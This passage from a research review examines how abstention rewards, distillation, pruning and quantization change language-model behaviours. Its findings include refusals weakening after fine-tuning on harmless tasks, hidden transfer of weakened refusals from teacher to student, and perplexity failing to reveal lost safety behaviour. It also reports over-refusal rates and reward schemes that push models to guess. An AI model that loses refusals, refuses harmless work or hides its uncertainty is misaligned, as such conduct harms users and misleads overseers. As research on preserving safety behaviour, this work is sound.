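
### Rewarding abstention itself

Abstain-R1 rewards a model for abstaining and for explaining what is missing. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning on a mix of problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. In addition to a reward for correct formatting, the model earned the following rewards:

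| Response | Solvable problem | Unanswerable problem |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" with a wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |

The penalty for abstaining on a solvable problem has a large effect on when a model abstains. Suppose the model would solve a problem 10% of the time if it were solvable, and its explanation would be right if the problem were unanswerable. With the penalty, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering only if the model thinks there is at least a 52% chance that the problem is unanswerable. Without the penalty, 9% is enough. In the experiment, the version without a penalty abstained on 36.2% of answerable questions, compared with 20.4% for the version with the full penalty.

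Even with the penalty, this reward teaches a model to recognise defective questions, which is useful, but not to admit when a solvable problem is too hard for it. On such a problem, a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" earns −1, so the model maximises its reward by guessing whenever it judges that a solution exists.

The table compares the finished model with the model it started from and with a version trained without unanswerable questions. All figures are percentages from the main test.

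| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention on answerable questions | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 |

Abstain-R1 also gave a correct explanation for 55.1% of the unanswerable questions, according to an automated judge. Liang and colleagues conclude that it preserves performance on answerable questions. That is true compared with the starting model, but Abstain-R1 scores about 10 points lower than the version trained without unanswerable questions. The model in the middle row almost never abstained, which confirms the hallucination tax in a newer experiment.

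The gains were smaller outside the main test, which the researchers had built from the same collections as their fine-tuning data. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1% on Abstain-QA and from 82.3% to 91.4% on SelfAware. Prompting alone achieved much of the gain on the main test. With five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, the starting model abstained on 59.2% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, but it also abstained on 23.2% of the answerable ones.

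### Hedges worth losing

Developers may have good reasons to train a model to express less doubt. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors but is useless. Kalai and colleagues also point out that exact statements of confidence can sound absurd, such as saying that one is "1/365 certain" of somebody's birthday. Olmo 3's developers wanted more direct answers from one branch of the model, and developers with that goal could reasonably decide that routine caveats waste the reader's time. So a drop in hedging doesn't show whether the lost hedges were useful.

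A warning is useful only if the model gives it more often when it is likely to be wrong. If a model hedges on 20% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, users lose no useful information when training removes the hedges. They do lose useful information if the model hedges on 5% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, even though the overall rate of hedging may be similar.

By this standard, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's abstentions were a poor guide to which questions had no answer. In Liang and colleagues' main test, it abstained on 18.8% of the answerable questions and only 9.4% of the unanswerable ones, though some of the answerable questions may have been too hard for it. DeepSeek-V3 abstained on 10.9% of the answerable questions and 58.4% of the unanswerable ones, so losing its abstentions would matter much more.

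## What does a student model fail to inherit from its teacher?

When a developer distils a teacher model into a student, the student may never learn behaviours that the teacher shows only rarely. Training on answers to harmless questions can also weaken refusals that the student already had. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) calls distillation a "lossy projection" of the teacher's behaviour, because a student can match the teacher's main test score and still lose other abilities. Yet students can pick up a teacher's general tendencies from text that seems unrelated to those tendencies.

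### Text, probabilities and scores

In the simplest form of distillation, the teacher generates responses and the developer trains the student on them with supervised fine-tuning. If the developer samples responses at random from the teacher's probabilities and keeps them all, the training loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. With unlimited examples and a large enough student, the student would therefore show even the rarest behaviour as often as the teacher does. In practice the examples are limited, and developers often choose which ones to keep.

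Training on the teacher's probabilities gives the student more information than training on its text alone. At each position in a text, the student learns to match the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token. If the teacher opens 0.1% of its responses with "Unfortunately", the student learns from that probability at the start of every response, including those that open differently. But it gets no training on the rest of a refusal unless some response contains one.

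Storing a probability for every token takes a lot of space, so developers often keep only the teacher's k most likely tokens at each position. The other tokens then contribute nothing to the training signal. *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the student can still produce them. If training rescales the k remaining probabilities to add up to 1, it doesn't control the total probability of all the other tokens, which tends to grow in the student. The student then produces more unlikely tokens, but not necessarily the ones that begin the teacher's rare behaviours.

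In on-policy distillation, the student writes responses and the teacher's probabilities are used to score them. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, favour this approach because it lets the teacher correct mistakes that the student makes. However, the teacher can't score a rare behaviour, such as a refusal, if the student never produces it. The usual objective, a reverse KL divergence, also does little to make the student start refusing. If the teacher begins a refusal 0.1% of the time and the student never does, the reverse KL at that position is only about 0.001, whereas the forward KL would be infinite.

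### Fifty examples in 50,000

Suppose a teacher abstains in 0.1% of its responses, and a developer collects 50,000 responses to train a student. The number of abstentions among them depends on how the developer collects the responses and on whether the teacher abstains at random or in reaction to particular prompts.

| Method of collection | Teacher has a 0.1% chance of abstaining on every prompt | Teacher always abstains on 1 prompt in 1,000 |
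|---|---|---|
| Random sampling at temperature 1 | about 50 | about 50 |
| Random sampling at temperature 0.6 | 0 or 1 | about 50 |
| Always the likeliest response | 0 | about 50 |
| Only responses with the right answer | 0 | 0 |

The second row assumes that a single token decides whether the teacher abstains. A temperature of 0.6 raises the odds to the power 1/0.6, so a chance of 1 in 1,000 becomes about 1 in 100,000. The right-hand column assumes that the developer's prompts resemble the ones on which the teacher abstains. If the developer used only solvable maths problems, every number in that column would be zero.

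Filtering for right answers removes abstentions by design, and some methods filter out doubt more directly. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) treats uncertainty inherited from the teacher as a fault and discards examples on which the teacher is very uncertain. This filter would also remove examples where the teacher is very uncertain because the question has no clear answer. After distillation, the students' uncertainty was closer to their own earlier level than to the teacher's. The paper measures uncertainty from the models' probabilities, so it doesn't show that the students expressed less doubt in words.

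Even 50 examples of abstention may not be enough to teach a student model to abstain. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) suggest that rare behaviours get less supervision than common patterns, and that a small student's limited capacity makes the imbalance worse. They offer this as a possible explanation for students' lower truthfulness but do not test it separately. The explanation is plausible because a student that ignored all 50 abstentions could still imitate the other 99.9% of the responses perfectly.

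The number of responses per prompt may matter too. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) trained small students on one GPT-2 response per biomedical question. The students' answers varied less than the teacher's, which Cui and Pei attribute to the single sample. In another of their experiments, however, 20 students varied slightly more than the teacher. A student trained on one response per prompt can also still learn a behaviour's rate, such as one abstention in about 1,000 responses, from thousands of similar prompts. Training on five responses per prompt made the students' variability follow the teacher's more closely, but the match was still poor.

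Some losses from teacher to student are desirable. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that students picked up the teacher's general abilities but not most of the training examples that only the teacher had memorised.

### How harmless tasks weaken refusals

Students often start as chat models that already refuse some requests. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, tested whether these refusals survive distillation on harmless tasks. They paired three small chat models with larger teachers from the same families and trained the small models on Dolly, a public set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions with reference answers. Half of the training loss came from the reference answers and half from the teacher's probabilities.

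The researchers trained each student twice, once with the model's chat template and once without. A chat template adds special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. All the tests in the next table used the template, as a deployed chatbot would. The figures are the percentages of harmful requests that the student fulfilled, so higher numbers mean fewer refusals.

| Student | Test | Before | Trained without template | Trained with template |
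|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |

Refusals became rarer in every case when training used the template. The students also became better at following ordinary instructions.

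Much of the loss occurs even without a teacher. When the researchers fine-tuned the same students on the reference answers alone, with the template, Qwen fulfilled 31.9% of the HarmBench requests and Gemma 53.2% of the SORRY-Bench requests, both slightly more than after distillation. On HarmBench, distillation did increase the loss for Llama, which fulfilled 22.5% of requests after plain fine-tuning and 39.8% after distillation. A likely cause of the loss common to both methods is that the training data contain thousands of requests that the model should help with and none that it should refuse.

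In Budathoki and colleagues' results, the combination of templates seems to matter more than the student's template alone, which they call the main cause. Gemma fulfilled 51.4% of the SORRY-Bench requests when both models had used the template in training, but 18.3% when only the student had and 16.9% when only the teacher had. Perhaps a student learns less in general from a teacher that sees the same text in a different format.

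The researchers suggest training without the template and deploying with it. This partly moves the loss to another format, although the results in the table look good. In tests without the template, the Gemma student trained without it fulfilled 41.0% of SORRY-Bench requests, up from 19.9% before distillation. The Qwen student trained without the template fulfilled 57.7%, more than the 54.1% for the Qwen student trained with it.

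The study used only small students, one set of instructions and automated judges. It also used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, so training all the weights could make the loss of behaviours larger or smaller.

### Refusals that moved to other questions

A model can start refusing more questions of one kind and fewer of another. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They asked about events from August to December 2025, after all the models' training data ended, so the models should usually decline to answer. They also asked for verdicts on short moral scenarios, which the models should give. The table shows the percentage of questions the models declined.

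| Models | Events after training | Harmless moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat models | 24.52 | 0.52 |
| Distilled from a reasoning teacher | 8.15 | 32.00 |
| Trained with reinforcement learning | 16.66 | 15.77 |
| Fine-tuned on written-out reasoning | 77.39 | 82.73 |

The distilled models declined to answer a third as often on questions about recent events, where they lacked the information, and about 60 times as often on questions they had no reason to decline. If a test contained equal numbers of both kinds of question, the overall rate of declining would rise from 12.5% to 20.1%, which would hide the drop on recent events. In a separate test, where examples in the prompt showed the models how to protect personal data, the distilled models disclosed such data in 5.12% of cases, compared with 22.36% for the ordinary models.

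The last row of the table shows the risk of generalising from a method's name. Fine-tuning on written-out reasoning is close to distillation from text, yet models trained this way declined most questions of both kinds. They also declined 73.55% of questions about 2023, a year their training data covered.

Kini and colleagues compared the distilled models with ordinary chat models, not with their teachers. If the teachers also declined many moral questions, the distilled models may have inherited that behaviour. The researchers therefore found that the refusal patterns differed, but not which part of the difference came from the teachers.

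### Traits that nobody meant to pass on

Experiments with teachers that differ in only one respect provide direct evidence that students inherit unintended traits. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two teachers from Qwen3-32B with opposite attitudes to harm. They measured these attitudes with ManagerBench, a set of scenarios where a model can either pursue a business goal despite a stated risk to people or give up some of the goal to avoid the risk. One teacher avoided the harmful option in 24.9% of scenarios and the other in 56.3%.

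Both teachers then answered science, technology and maths questions unrelated to safety. Tang and Yen kept only correct answers to questions that every version of the teacher could solve. The training data contained no harmful requests and no refusals. The students came from different model families or an older generation. The table shows how often two of the students avoided harm, in percent.

| Student | Learned from harm-accepting teacher | Learned from harm-avoiding teacher | Gap | Gap without divergence tokens |
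|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.01 | 58.73 | 27.72 | 19.61 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.05 | 51.53 | 23.48 | 9.50 |

The teachers themselves were 31.4 points apart, so most of the difference reached the students through correct answers to science questions.

To find out how, the researchers looked for divergence tokens, positions where the two teachers would choose different next tokens after the same text. These made up about 2% of positions and were often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving them out of the training loss narrowed the gap by 29% for Qwen and 59% for Granite, while leaving out the same number of random positions did not narrow it consistently. Paraphrasing by a third model did not remove the gap either. On-policy distillation, in which the teachers wrote no text, still produced gaps of 7.4 and 9.1 points.

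The effect was less reliable with teachers built from a Mistral model, and Granite students of those teachers hardly differed. Students also showed no consistent difference on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. This is weak evidence that refusals are harder to transfer this way, because the teachers' scores were nearly the same as each other's on both tests.

Tang and Yen build on *Subliminal Learning*, by Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025). In that study, a teacher that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Nature Asia's summary of the 2026 journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports the researchers' cautions that traits such as a favourite animal are very simple and that nobody yet knows exactly how the data carry them.

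A partial explanation is that a preference slightly changes how often the teacher writes particular numbers. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies as a biased teacher. These sequences still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia, a family of small models, but only 5% to 36% in the OLMo family, so the order and context of the numbers must matter as well.

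Transfer is much stronger if the teacher and the student start from the same model. When they did, 97% of Pythia students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and the median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When the teacher and the student were Pythia models with different initial weights and a different order of training data, only 19% did, and the median gain was 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect depends on LoRA and disappears when training adjusts all the weights. However, Tang and colleagues found the effect when training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model, so LoRA isn't strictly necessary.

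A teacher's weakened refusals can spread in the same way. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened the refusals of two chat models by varying amounts, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on each weakened model's answers to harmless prompts. At the strongest setting, the Qwen2.5 teacher fulfilled 92% of harmful requests and its student 60%, compared with 6% for a student of the unmodified teacher. The Llama 2 student fulfilled only 5% when its teacher fulfilled 45%, but 33% when its teacher fulfilled 97%. Each figure comes from 100 test prompts, so small differences are unreliable.

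### What decides whether a trait carries over?

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared a broad trait with a narrow one in the same setup. They trained some teachers on science benchmark questions and others to refuse prompts containing certain trigger words and answer all other prompts normally. Students then learned from number sequences or from 3,000 general questions, using either the teacher's text or its probabilities.

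Students did not learn the narrow refusal from their teachers' text. The teachers refused 99.6% of prompts with a trigger, but students trained on their text refused 1.72%, compared with 2.19% for the same models before distillation. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities refused 20.47% on average and 85.5% in the best case, which used ordinary questions and trigger words that were common in those questions. The average was 9.9% when students learned from probabilities on number sequences, so both the type of signal and the choice of prompts mattered.

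Benchmark knowledge did seem to pass through text. Average accuracy on GPQA, the science test, rose from 26.3% to 31.1% after training on the teachers' answers to general questions, and to 29.4% after training on numbers. The evidence from numbers is weak. Only one student had a control, and it scored 28.3% with numbers from a teacher without benchmark training and 29.8% with numbers from the benchmark-trained teacher, a difference of about three questions. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, the same comparison gave 47.4% and 56.3%. Most runs used a single random seed, but the difference between text and probabilities for the refusals is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it.

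These results suggest that whether a student inherits a trait depends largely on how much of the training signal the trait affects. Suppose the 50,000 responses in the earlier example average 300 tokens each, or 15 million positions. A disposition that changes 2% of token choices leaves traces at 300,000 positions, spread across almost all the responses. Abstentions in 0.1% of the responses occupy 15,000 positions, all in 50 responses that a filter for right answers would delete. A refusal that depends on a trigger leaves hardly any trace in text without the trigger.

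The same reasoning applies to the students that lost their own refusals, because training on Dolly gave them no practice in refusing. In König and colleagues' experiment, the weakened refusals probably spread because changing the teacher also affected its ordinary answers.

This account is still an inference, because none of the studies followed a naturally rare behaviour, such as an abstention in 0.1% of responses, from a teacher to a student. The traits in these experiments were either common or deliberately implanted. The amount of signal also can't be the only factor, since the same number sequences have much less effect on a student that started from different weights.

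Developers can strengthen the training signal for a rare behaviour by choosing prompts that call for it. Shang and colleagues tried to pass on the robust refusals of a small model whose pre-training had included safety material. They had students respond to prompts drawn from that material and scored the responses using the small model's probabilities. After further training on school maths problems, the share of harmful requests that a 1.7-billion-parameter student fulfilled rose by 5.00 percentage points, compared with 11.58 for a model with ordinary safety training. The method also worked for larger students from another model family.

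## What do pruning and quantization remove first?

Pruning and quantization start with a model that already has the behaviours a distilled student would have to learn. Pruning deletes parts of the model, and quantization stores its weights with fewer bits. In image classifiers, heavy pruning did the most damage on ambiguous and unusual pictures. In small language models, deleting whole layers nearly eliminated the ability to do mathematics and call software functions, and made refusals of unsafe requests much rarer. The effects of 4-bit quantization are less consistent. Refusals became rarer in some models and more common in others, and in many they hardly changed.

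### The images that pruned networks get wrong

For *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained networks to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They pruned some networks during training by setting the smallest weights to zero. Even without pruning, two networks trained from different random starting points disagree about some images, so the researchers trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and compared the groups.

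The researchers called an image a pruning-identified exemplar if the label that the pruned models chose most often differed from the one that the unpruned models chose most often. They later broadened the term to compression-identified exemplar. The definition doesn't depend on the correct label, so it also works for unlabelled images. They also tested whether each class had lost more or less accuracy than the average.

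| Compression | Accuracy | Classes that changed differently from the average | Images with a different majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 16-bit weights | 76.7% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights and arithmetic | 76.5% | 119 | 2,093 |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

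The smaller numbers in this table may be mostly noise. The test for each class has a 5% false-positive rate, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would seem to change by chance. Similarly, about 2,000 images changed label even when accuracy hardly moved, possibly because of ordinary variation between training runs. The numbers for 70% and 90% pruning are far too large to explain this way. The classes that did worse also lost more on average than the others gained.

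The affected images were already difficult for unpruned networks, which classified only 39.8% of a sample correctly. In a study with 85 participants, 43.6% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab, compared with 8.9% of the other images. But 20.1% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 8.9% of the others, so some of the lost answers were not worth keeping.

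### Did pruning hurt under-represented people more?

The follow-up study, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020), tested models that identify blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond women made up 14% of the training images and blond men only 0.85%. Pruning 95% of the weights lowered accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%, but false positives rose by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women. Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression sacrifices rare features to preserve overall performance.

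Their detailed results support this conclusion less clearly. Pruning raised the share of men without blond hair whom the network labelled blond (false positives) only from 0.93% to about 1.4%. The unpruned networks already failed to recognise 63% of blond men (false negatives), and the pruned ones missed about 68%. Among blond women, a much larger group, the share missed rose more, from 19% to about 27%. Total errors rose by about a quarter for both sexes. The difference by age was clearer, with errors rising by 49% among older men and 8% among younger men.

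Later studies found more evidence of uneven damage. *Measure Twice, Cut Once* (2021) deliberately removed training images from 15 classes of another image collection. One form of pruning was about as accurate overall as methods that added distillation, but the rate at which networks missed some classes changed by 300%. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) traces such differences to two properties of each group. If pruning changes the weights by d, a group's error changes by approximately

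g·d + ½ dᵀHd

where g is the gradient of the group's error, meaning its slope as the weights change, and H is the Hessian, which describes how that slope itself changes. Training brings the average slope over all examples close to zero, but a small group contributes little to the average and can still have a steep slope of its own. The study also found that a modified form of retraining could remove most of the disparity.

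### What language models lose with their layers

Research on language models has mostly compared different abilities rather than common and rare examples of the same ability. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) pruned four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. A language model passes its input through a stack of blocks, and the researchers deleted the blocks that changed their input least, measured as one minus the cosine similarity between a block's input and output. They deleted two of the 16 blocks in both Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B, four of 24 in SmolLM2-1.7B and seven of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

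The researchers then retrained the pruned models on answers written by the original models, keeping only answers that passed a check, such as whether a mathematics result was correct. The table shows how much of the original score remained for each ability, as a range across the four models. A million tokens is a very short training run.

| Ability | After pruning | After 1 million tokens of retraining | After 4.48 million |
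|---|---|---|---|
| Calling functions correctly | 0–5% | 54–97% | 62–98% |
| School mathematics | 0–7% | 15–38% | 29–58% |
| Writing data in a required format | 4–49% | 73–149% | 75–133% |
| Following instructions | 20–66% | 58–71% | 59–77% |
| General knowledge | 57–87% | 67–115% | 67–115% |
| Safety | 75–85% | 96–104% | 97–102% |

Safety and knowledge held up less well than the table suggests. A model can get 25% on the knowledge test by guessing, and a model that never refuses anything gets 50% on the safety test. Subtracting these baselines shows that the pruned models kept 29% to 64% of their original safety score. The share of the knowledge score they kept ranged from 68% for SmolLM2 to none for Llama, which had scored only slightly above chance before pruning.

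Function calling and mathematics may be so fragile because they require many correct tokens in a row. If an answer needs 100 correct tokens and the chance of getting each one right falls from 99.9% to 97%, the chance of a fully correct answer falls from 90% to 5%. The knowledge test, by contrast, only compares the probabilities of four answer letters. This explanation fits the finding that most of Llama's and Qwen's failed function calls were not in a readable format.

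Retraining restored much of the function calling, but mathematics recovered slowly. Dhoka and colleagues also tried using 21 short trial runs to plan a better mix of training data. With a million tokens of final retraining, the planned mixes improved mathematics in Llama and OLMo, though only one improvement, in OLMo, held up after they allowed for variation between training runs. The trials used 3.48 million tokens. Using those tokens for longer retraining with an equal mix did at least as well in every model, because short trials could not show whether an ability was recovering slowly or not at all.

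In three of the four models, average retention was 5 to 18 percentage points lower when retraining adjusted only the last three blocks than when it used small trainable parts added to every block. The recovery figures may be too high because the retraining data closely resembled the tests.

### Why refusal needs two numbers

The four models refused between 66% and 97% of unsafe prompts before pruning, and between 29% and 51% afterwards. The researchers identified refusals by searching for 27 common phrases, which matched a human reader's judgments on 92% of a sample. They did not check whether the other responses were harmful, and a badly damaged model might answer a dangerous question with nonsense.

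The safety score averages the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts but answered only 49% of harmless ones, so its score was (97 + 49)/2 = 73. The planned retraining mix for Qwen contained no data on refusals, and the resulting model refused 50% of unsafe prompts and answered 94% of harmless ones, for a score of (50 + 94)/2 = 72. By this measure, the repair restored safety almost completely, even though the model now complied with half of the unsafe prompts.

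The model improved greatly on harmless prompts but got seriously worse on unsafe ones, so a developer who tested only one kind would miss one of these changes. Retraining with an equal mix, which included refusals, had the opposite result. The original model had written the training answers, so the retrained model also learned its over-refusal and declined 59% of harmless prompts. Some developers might prefer the more permissive model, but they need the refusal rates on both kinds of prompt to make that choice.

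### Why perplexity can miss lost refusals

Developers often check a compressed model by its perplexity, which measures how well it predicts a sample of text. It is

exp(average of −log p(token))

where p(token) is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better. The average can hide the loss of a refusal because very few tokens determine whether a model refuses. Suppose that one token in 10,000 begins a refusal and that its probability falls from 90% to 10%. The average rises by ln(9)/10,000, or 0.00022, which would raise a perplexity of 7.23 to only 7.232. If the sample is ordinary prose, it may not contain any refusals at all.

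The methods that choose the rounded weights have a similar blind spot. Many of them minimise the reconstruction error

‖WX − Q(W)Q(X)‖²

where W is a layer's weights, X is its input on some sample text and Q is the rounding. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, point out that this objective contains no information about behaviour. Two errors of the same size count equally, even if one changes a synonym and the other turns a refusal into compliance.

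A quantized chat model could lose behaviours that post-training taught it and still score better on perplexity. In Wee and colleagues' tests, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a perplexity of 6.14 on Wikipedia text, which is better than the chat version's 7.23. Quantization that moved the chat model back towards the base model could therefore improve its perplexity.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports such a failure after quantizing the KV cache, a model's working memory of the text so far. Perplexity stayed near its original level at bit widths where most of the 11 models had already lost their safety behaviour. Perplexity does catch some failures, such as that of Qwen-2.5-7B, where it jumped from 6.9 at 8 bits to about 1,800 at 6 bits.

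Other quality measures can also miss the loss of refusals. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and number format, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. In ten of them, a standard score for text quality rose, or fell by no more than about 2 points, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the ten used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular methods that use sample text to choose 4-bit weights. Llama 3.2 1B's refusal rate fell by 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ, while its quality score rose by more than 8 points with each. Mistral 7B's refusal rate fell by 16 points with AWQ and 12 with GPTQ.

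Some of these drops may be changes in wording. When an automated judge scored the responses, no GPTQ model's refusal rate changed by more than 51 points. Models that lost refusals tended to begin their remaining refusals in more varied ways. Kadadekar built a quick screening test from such changes, which flagged all ten dangerous cases and cleared about half of the compressed models. But its settings came from the same 51 combinations, so the test may work less well on others.

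### Evidence that 4 bits can be harmless

Several studies found little harm at the same bit widths. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025), five linguists rated answers to 1,067 provocative questions. They judged 90.59% of the original Llama 3.1 8B's answers safe, compared with 90.75% after 4-bit quantization with the QUIK method. The share fell to 78.81% after 2-bit quantization with a different method.

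However, QUIK did not preserve safety in every model. According to an automated judge, it lowered Mistral 7B's share of safe answers from 84.8% to 76.4%, while AWQ lowered it only to 83.1%. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier findings that compression can weaken or strengthen refusals, and that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes improves trustworthiness. In Kadadekar's own results for Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format common on personal computers, refusals changed by less than 3 points in all six models, according to the automated judge.

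Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, offers an explanation for these disagreements. Rounding adds small errors to the weights, in a pattern that depends on the method. To test whether the pattern matters or only the size of the errors, Kaya also altered the original weights by adding random errors of the same size, and by adding the rounding errors with their signs reversed.

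Qwen2.5-3B received harmful requests along with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, to test how easily it would continue. Llama-3.2-3B received jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, and wrote its answers from the beginning. The table shows the percentage-point change in harmful continuations or fulfilled requests, so positive numbers mean weaker refusals.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
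|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantization | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Standard 4-bit quantization | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Random errors of the same size, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Standard 4-bit errors, reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Only the standard 4-bit changes were statistically significant. They went in opposite directions, and random errors of the same size had almost no effect on average. A third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either setting. The 4-bit Llama model also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so its result isn't a clear improvement in safety.

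Likelihood, which perplexity measures, was also a poor guide to changes in behaviour here. When Kaya added only half of the rounding error to Llama, its perplexity on harmless replies rose by about 0.5%, but the share of jailbreak requests it fulfilled fell by 5.8 percentage points. The 4-bit format that damaged Qwen2.5-3B's likelihood most did not significantly change how often the model continued harmful answers.

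Tests of the same method on the same model can also give different results. Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ each lowered Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate by more than 20 points. In Kaya's test, AWQ made no significant difference to this model, and GPTQ lowered the share of requests it fulfilled by 5.2 points. The prompts and software differed, so both results could be right. Both studies found little net change with 8-bit quantization and Q4_K_M, which makes the case for them stronger, though only in models of up to 7 billion parameters. For other 4-bit versions, developers need to test the exact file they will release.

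### Repairing or preventing the damage

Developers can train a quantized model to recover lost refusals. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the same prompts to the original and quantized models, then applies DPO with the original's answers as preferred and the quantized model's as rejected. It updates only the weights that seem most important for safety, ranking them by the product of each weight and the gradient of the loss. A 4-bit Llama 2 chat model fulfilled 42.2% of harmful requests before the repair, 1.8% after 60% of its weights were updated, and 13.9% when only 20% were updated.

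Rounding probably caused little of that damage. The quantization method, QLoRA, also fine-tunes the model. An 8-bit version fulfilled almost as many harmful requests (41.7%). As with distillation on harmless tasks, the fine-tuning may have weakened the refusals.

AWQ involves no fine-tuning, so it gives a better test of rounding. The paper's text reports that the original Llama 2 fulfilled 29.8% of harmful requests and the AWQ version 42.4%, but its detailed results show that these figures come from different sampling settings. Across six matched settings, the averages were 24.6% for the original and 36.4% for the 4-bit AWQ version. When Chen and colleagues kept the most safety-relevant weights at 16 bits, the average fell to 25.0%. The model's score on a general conversation test hardly changed, but that test doesn't measure over-refusal.

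Wee and colleagues instead change the objective used during quantization. Their method adjusts how the network represents its weights before rounding, so as to minimise

KL(chat model ‖ quantized model) − α × KL(base model ‖ quantized model)

The first term pulls the quantized model towards the chat model, and the second pushes it away from the base model. Applying the push to every possible token can severely damage the model, because the objective keeps improving as the tokens the base model favours become less likely. With α = 1, this raised perplexity above 69,000. The researchers therefore apply the push only to the 500 tokens on which the chat and base models differ most, and the pull only to the chat model's 500 most likely tokens.

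Both the weights and the intermediate results were rounded to 4 bits, a harsher test than rounding the weights alone. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.6 on SafetyBench before quantization, 57.5 with the best existing method and 60.1 with the new one. The new method's perplexity was slightly worse, at 8.41 compared with 8.29. The gain in safety may be smaller than it looks, because the score moved between 58.1 and 60.1 as α changed, without a steady trend. For Qwen2-7B, the new method scored only 0.3 points higher than the best existing one.

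SafetyBench also consists of multiple-choice questions, so it tests whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour, not whether it refuses. Kharinaev and colleagues gave it to Llama 3.1 8B and a copy from which researchers had removed the tendency to refuse, and both scored 73.9. Wee and colleagues have more direct evidence for only one model, Qwen2-7B, on which attacks meant to elicit harmful answers succeeded least often with their method.

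## Is the vanished behaviour gone, or only hard to reach?

A model that has stopped showing a behaviour can often still produce it under a different prompt or after brief retraining. In one set of experiments, models trained towards one side of a value disagreement almost never chose the other side, even when told to, but they could still argue for it in their own words. Asking a model for several answers at once also restores much of the variety that seems lost when it gives one at a time.

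### Four tests

A language model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so a vanished behaviour never has a probability of zero. The practical question is how hard it is to get the behaviour back. Suppose a model used to abstain on unanswerable questions and now answers all of them. A developer can try four things to make it abstain again.

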